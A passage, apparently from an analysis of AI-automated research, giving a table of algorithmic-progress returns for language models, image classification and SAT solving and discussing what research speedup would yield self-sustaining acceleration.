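| Language models, with 3-fold yearly progress | 1 | 15% |
| Image classification | 1.44 | 11% |
| Language models, with 10-fold yearly progress | 2.1 | 7% |
| SAT solving | 3.54 | 4% |

If returns match those from Stockfish or image classification, 9% is too little for self-sustaining acceleration, but it would already be enough if they match those from SAT solving or the faster estimate for language models. These calculations assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If their gains depend on more training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would need to speed up research by more than the table implies.
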